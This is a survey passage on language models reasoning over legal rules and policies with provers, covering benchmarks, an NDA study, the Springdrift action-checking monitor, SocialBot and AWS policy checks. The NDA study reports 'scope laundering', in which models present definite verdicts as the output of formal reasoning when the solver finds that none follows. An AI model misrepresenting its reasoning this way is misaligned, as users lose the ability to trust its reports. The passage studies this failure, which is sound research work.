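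*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test of 2026 models, with 1,379 tasks in law and finance. In each task, the model must reach a decision from rules and facts in English, without using a prover. Isabelle has verified the correct answers. The rules include simplified Chinese criminal law, invented legal systems and a university's reimbursement policy. Average accuracy across 16 configurations was 53.86%, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 65.99%.

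| What the task involves | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking all policies | Does every department's access policy meet a privacy requirement? | 81% |
| Relating policies | An emergency order overrides a city regulation | 79% |
| Changing a policy | A medical exception alters the rule on business-class travel | 69% |
| Combining policies | A claim must satisfy both the university and its sponsor | 45% |
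| Selecting a policy | An employee's role and funding determine which rules apply | 44% |

Many tasks fall into several categories, so the rows overlap. At least 634 tasks involve both combining and selecting policies.

Wu and colleagues also changed one fact at a time in 250 cases and retested three configurations. When the change should have reversed a correct answer, the models failed to update it in 13% to 24% of cases. When the change should have made no difference, they altered their answer or gave none in 23% to 34% of cases. This instability is a good argument for using a prover, because its verdict changes only if the relevant formulas do.

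The benchmark contains no deontic operators, because each policy is a function that returns true or false for a given case. It therefore tests how well models apply rules, not whether they make the mistakes that Ozeki and colleagues found. It also doesn't show what the strongest models can do, because Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which they used to classify the other models' errors.

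### A valid proof of the wrong statement

If a language model mistranslates a contract into logic, a prover can derive a conclusion that follows from the formulas but not from the contract. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in real non-disclosure agreements. They asked five models to decide whether a contract passage implies a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The models either answered directly or first translated the text into first-order logic. After a translation, either the solver Z3 computed the answer or the model itself reported what a solver would find.

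| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over the formulas | Z3 solves the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every model scored higher when it imitated the solver than when Z3 solved the problem. Programming errors account for some of Z3's losses, and almost a quarter of DeepSeek's translations were still unusable after three repair attempts. A model imitating the solver can also guess the answer from the readable names in the formulas. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when a model presents a definite verdict as the result of formal reasoning, although Z3 finds that neither answer follows. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers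 Qwen's rate to 28.6%. A user who wants a proof should therefore check that the solver actually ran.

Running the solver doesn't help if the formulas are wrong. In one example, an agreement requires each party to return "any and all materials" on request, and the question is whether the recipient may keep some. The translation into first-order logic added axioms about permissions, return obligations and clauses that survive the contract, none of which the passage supports. In first-order logic, "may" and "must" are unrelated predicates unless an axiom connects them. A deontic logic might have made some of the added axioms unnecessary, because a duty to return everything would already exclude permission to keep something. Wang and colleagues suggest deontic logic as a next step.

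Some unstated assumptions are legitimate, however, and people disagree about which. When Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 examples by strict logic, they changed 71 from "implied" to "neither". For instance, an agreement that covers information "regardless of the way or form" of disclosure does not strictly imply that spoken information is covered, though most lawyers would read it that way. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and that a lawyer then accept or reject them. This would take much less work than reviewing the whole translation, but it would not catch an invented axiom already among the formulas.

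### Agents and products that check norms

Some agents already consult explicit norms as they run. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and checks its actions. In the full check, a language model first scores a proposed action for problems such as leaked passwords or an unprofessional tone. If the score is high enough, a "normative calculus" compares the relevant norms. Each norm has one of 14 levels, from ethical down to aesthetic, and a strength of Required, Ought or Indifferent. The calculus applies fixed rules to decide which norm prevails, then returns a verdict and a list of the rules it used.

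Required and Ought work as ranks, although they look like deontic operators. The calculus does not derive one duty from another, and Brady describes it as a "deterministic priority-based rule system". A small change in the scores it receives can also change its verdict. In one example, an email scores 0.51 against a limit of 0.50. If the model had rated the email's tone one point less objectionable, the score would have been 0.49, within the limit.

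Brady tested all 7,056 pairs of 84 possible norms and found that the same pair always gives the same result. But judging by the published counts, the program may check only one norm in each pair for impossible demands. If so, an impossible demand in the other norm could still prevail. Half of the 84 norms demand something impossible, so three quarters of the pairs contain at least one such norm, yet the axiom that voids impossible demands was applied in exactly half of the pairs. The evidence of use comes from one operator over 23 days, during which the system modified or rejected 37% of what it checked. Brady attributes the high rate to ongoing development and calls the calculus experimental.

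*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes SocialBot, a dialogue agent that is closer to deontic logic. SocialBot labels norms as obligatory, optional or impermissible, and infers from them what a user currently permits. Suppose Karli says, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", and later, "You may share my medical records." The narrower ban still applies, so SocialBot may share her records but not tell her husband about the prescriptions. If she had given the permission first and later banned sharing any records, the ban would have canceled the permission. If she gives no instructions, SocialBot keeps her information private.

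SocialBot answered all 1,536 test dialogues correctly. However, the dialogues were synthetic and concerned only the sharing of preferences, and a rule-based parser translated the sentences, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle free conversation. SocialBot also treats every obligation as a permission. If Karli says that it must tell her children about her health, it is allowed to tell them but never sets out to do so.

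Amazon Web Services made its policy checker, Automated Reasoning checks, generally available in August 2025. A language model extracts variables and if-then rules from a company's policy document, and later translates a chatbot's answers into the same variables. A solver then tests whether the rules support or contradict each answer. The rules use ordinary logic without deontic operators, so a duty has to be written as a condition, such as "if the processing was unlawful and the data remain, the company is not compliant". Because a language model does the translating, customers face the same risk of mistranslation as Wang and colleagues' contract readers, and have to check the extracted rules against their policy.
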